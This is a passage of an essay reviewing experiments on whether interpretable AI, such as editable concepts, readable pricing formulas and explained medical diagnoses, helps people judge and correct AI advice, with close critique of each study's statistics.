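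When the researchers excluded the people who never edited, accuracy in the editable condition for birds rose from 83 to 86 per cent. This was significantly better than the 79 per cent for label only, but only just (p = 0.049). Much of the case for editing depends on this comparison, which has a serious weakness. Participants who bothered to click may also have looked at the photographs more carefully. The label-only group presumably contained careless people too, but nobody could exclude them because they had no boxes to ignore. The people who never edited must have scored about 77 per cent, since

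(83 − 0.65 × 86) / 0.35 ≈ 77

Their lower score could mean that editing helps, or that less careful people don't edit.

Bogani and colleagues accept that self-selection may explain part of the improvement, but consider it unlikely to explain all of it, because excluding the same kind of participant from the email experiment brought no comparable improvement. The results in their own tables weaken this argument. For emails, editable concepts multiplied the odds of a right answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) by 1.65 compared with no help, and by 2.04 after the exclusion. Compared with label only, the figures were about 1.15 and 1.41, neither statistically significant. The exclusion therefore seems to have raised the email result as well, even though participants were no more accurate on the emails they edited (82 per cent) than on the rest (83 per cent).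 One would expect this pattern if the people who edit are simply more careful.

The comparison of individual birds provides somewhat better evidence that editing helps. Participants were right on 88 per cent of the birds for which they edited a concept and 79 per cent of the others, and the analysis partly accounted for differences between participants. But participants chose when to edit, and may have done so for the birds whose features they could see best. A cleaner experiment would require one group to check every box before answering.

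### A formula for apartment prices

A person can check a box marked "striped chest" against the photograph. Other transparent systems show how they weigh their inputs, which may be harder to judge. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments that tested such a system with 3,800 people.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a model. Some saw its formula and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two facts about the apartment or eight, but participants always saw all eight facts. The simpler formula was

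price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

in dollars. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction in nearly every case, so that only the presentation differed. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-part formula understood the model better. Their guesses of its predictions were more accurate than the other groups' by about 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how much participants vary), which is a large effect. Effect sizes here are calculated from the published test statistics. But on ordinary apartments, these people didn't follow the model more closely than people who saw an eight-part model as a black box. Following it would have helped, because the model alone was more accurate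 than the people using it.

To test whether people noticed large mistakes, the researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula values it at $1,516,000, including $1,050,000 for the bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula corrected this overestimate by about $37,000 (0.19 standard deviations) less than those who couldn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups didn't differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's.

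Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the three-bathroom apartment test in different settings. The last column shows how much less people corrected the model when they could see its formula.

| Experiment | People compared | Disadvantage of seeing the formula, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1, New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2, prices a tenth as high | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3, own estimate first | 802 | 0.01 |
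| 4, no warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | 0.00 |

### Testing for information overload

The researchers suspected that people overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because the formula gave them too much to look at. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they heard of the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. That fits the explanation, because making their own estimate first would have drawn their attention to the apartment.

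The result also has another possible explanation. In the first two experiments, participants could see their guess of the model's prediction while estimating the price. People who understood the formula had guessed a high figure for the three-bathroom apartment, which may have raised their own estimates. The fourth experiment therefore left out the guessing. Half the participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula still did worse, so the earlier guess can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the disadvantage disappeared for this apartment. For a more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations remained, which could be due to chance.

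This supports the overload explanation but doesn't prove it, because the message told people exactly what to look at and would probably have helped no matter why they had overlooked the bathrooms. An analysis the researchers hadn't planned also supports the overload explanation. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-part formula were worse at predicting the model's output than any other group, including those who saw no formula.

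The results of the apartment and email experiments are compatible. In the email experiment, readers could check a box against the text, and a wrong box could reveal a wrong answer. In the apartment experiments, the facts about the three-bathroom apartment and the arithmetic were correct, but the formula added $350,000 for a third bathroom even in a one-bedroom apartment. Participants could see that number but had to recognise that it made no sense in this case. A readable step may help more when people can compare it with something in front of them.

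Even a poor explanation can sometimes help people decide better. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, lay readers of radiology reports moved to the right answer after they saw the AI's explanation, on tasks where both their own judgement and the AI's prediction were wrong.

### What people say and what they follow

Trust can mean what people say about a system or how often they follow it. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-part formula rated their confidence in the model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people who saw the eight-part black box. But they didn't follow the model any more closely. The difference in confidence didn't reappear in the second experiment.

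In the experiments by Bogani and colleagues, overall trust didn't differ significantly between the groups with help. However, participants who had edited concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the system outperforms a novice. Their typical rating on a seven-point scale was 4, compared with 5, for birds and 3.5, compared with 4, for emails. Their lower ratings may have been justified, since editing had made them look at the model's mistakes. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a study of medical AI, summarises earlier research in which trust fell quickly after errors and was hard to restore.

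Whether people agree with a system at the right moments matters more than how often they agree. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each. The concept model was right on 70 per cent of them. The clinicians agreed with its first answer on 66 per cent of the images whose concepts they edited and 82 per cent of the others. The researchers conclude that editing helped the clinicians match their trust to the model's real accuracy. But with two possible diagnoses, someone who agreed with the model on a random 70 per cent of images would be right only

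0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

or 58 per cent of the time. The clinicians may also have edited the images on which they already disagreed with the model. Those who edited were right 78.6 per cent of the time and those who didn't 78.0 per cent, which with 12 people says little either way.

The same researchers had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play Blackjack with advice from a concept model. Showing players the concepts raised the share of correct moves from 84.6 to 91.0 per cent with an accurate model and from 78.1 to 81.4 per cent with a less accurate one. The evidence is weak because each group had 13 players and the statistical test checked only for an improvement. Editing the concepts made players agree with the model more but didn't significantly improve their moves, which Furby and colleagues take as a sign of over-trust. In both experiments, people's edits often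 made the concepts more accurate but not the model's answers, whereas simulated experts had produced much more encouraging results.

### Doctors with explained advice

Larger studies with doctors found that explanations improved diagnoses, but it is unclear whether this was because doctors caught more errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Every case included a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without help. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

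Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the second figure runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the benefit could be very small. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise wrong advice. It apparently did compared with the list of five diagnoses. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the top diagnosis on the list in 80.0 per cent of cases and the diagnosis with reasoning in 30.4 per cent. But those who saw a diagnosis without reasoning accepted wrong advice about as rarely, in 30.6 per cent of comparable cases.

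Part of the gain may come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on 80 per cent of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning and on 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for this difference still favoured the reasoning. But the reasoning brought no significant benefit in the cases where all formats were equally right or equally wrong, though the researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format made the most difference. The radiologists also tended to follow correct advice more often when it came with reasoning, so the reasoning may have increased their reliance on correct advice more than their reliance on wrong advice.

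In Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues' *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists each judged 16 images of moles and melanomas. They first saw only the AI's diagnosis, and later judged the same images with an explanation that named a feature of the lesion and marked where it was. Their average accuracy, counting melanomas and moles equally, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent, or less than half an extra correct image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

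Because the round with explanations always came second, some of the improvement may come from seeing the images again. Chanda and colleagues respond that doctors remember medical images poorly, but the evidence for this comes from radiology. The network also produced the feature and the diagnosis as separate outputs, so a dermatologist who found the feature convincing still hadn't checked how the network reached its diagnosis. Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists looked at more points when they disagreed with the AI, with or without an explanation. It couldn't show whether they were checking the lesion or trying to make sense of the advice.

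### People who look for faults in advance

The participants in these experiments all judged one case at a time. An engineer repairing a system can compare thousands of cases, change a stage and run the system again, so the participants' small gains don't show how much readable stages would help with that work.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a readable model in this way when they designed their apartment experiments. To invent an apartment that the model would overprice, they looked at the formula, saw how much it added for each bathroom and combined three bathrooms with one bedroom. They write that such analysis would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the formula helped them predict the model's mistake, although it made participants worse at noticing it. The researchers were looking for a weakness in the model, while the participants were trying to price an apartment.
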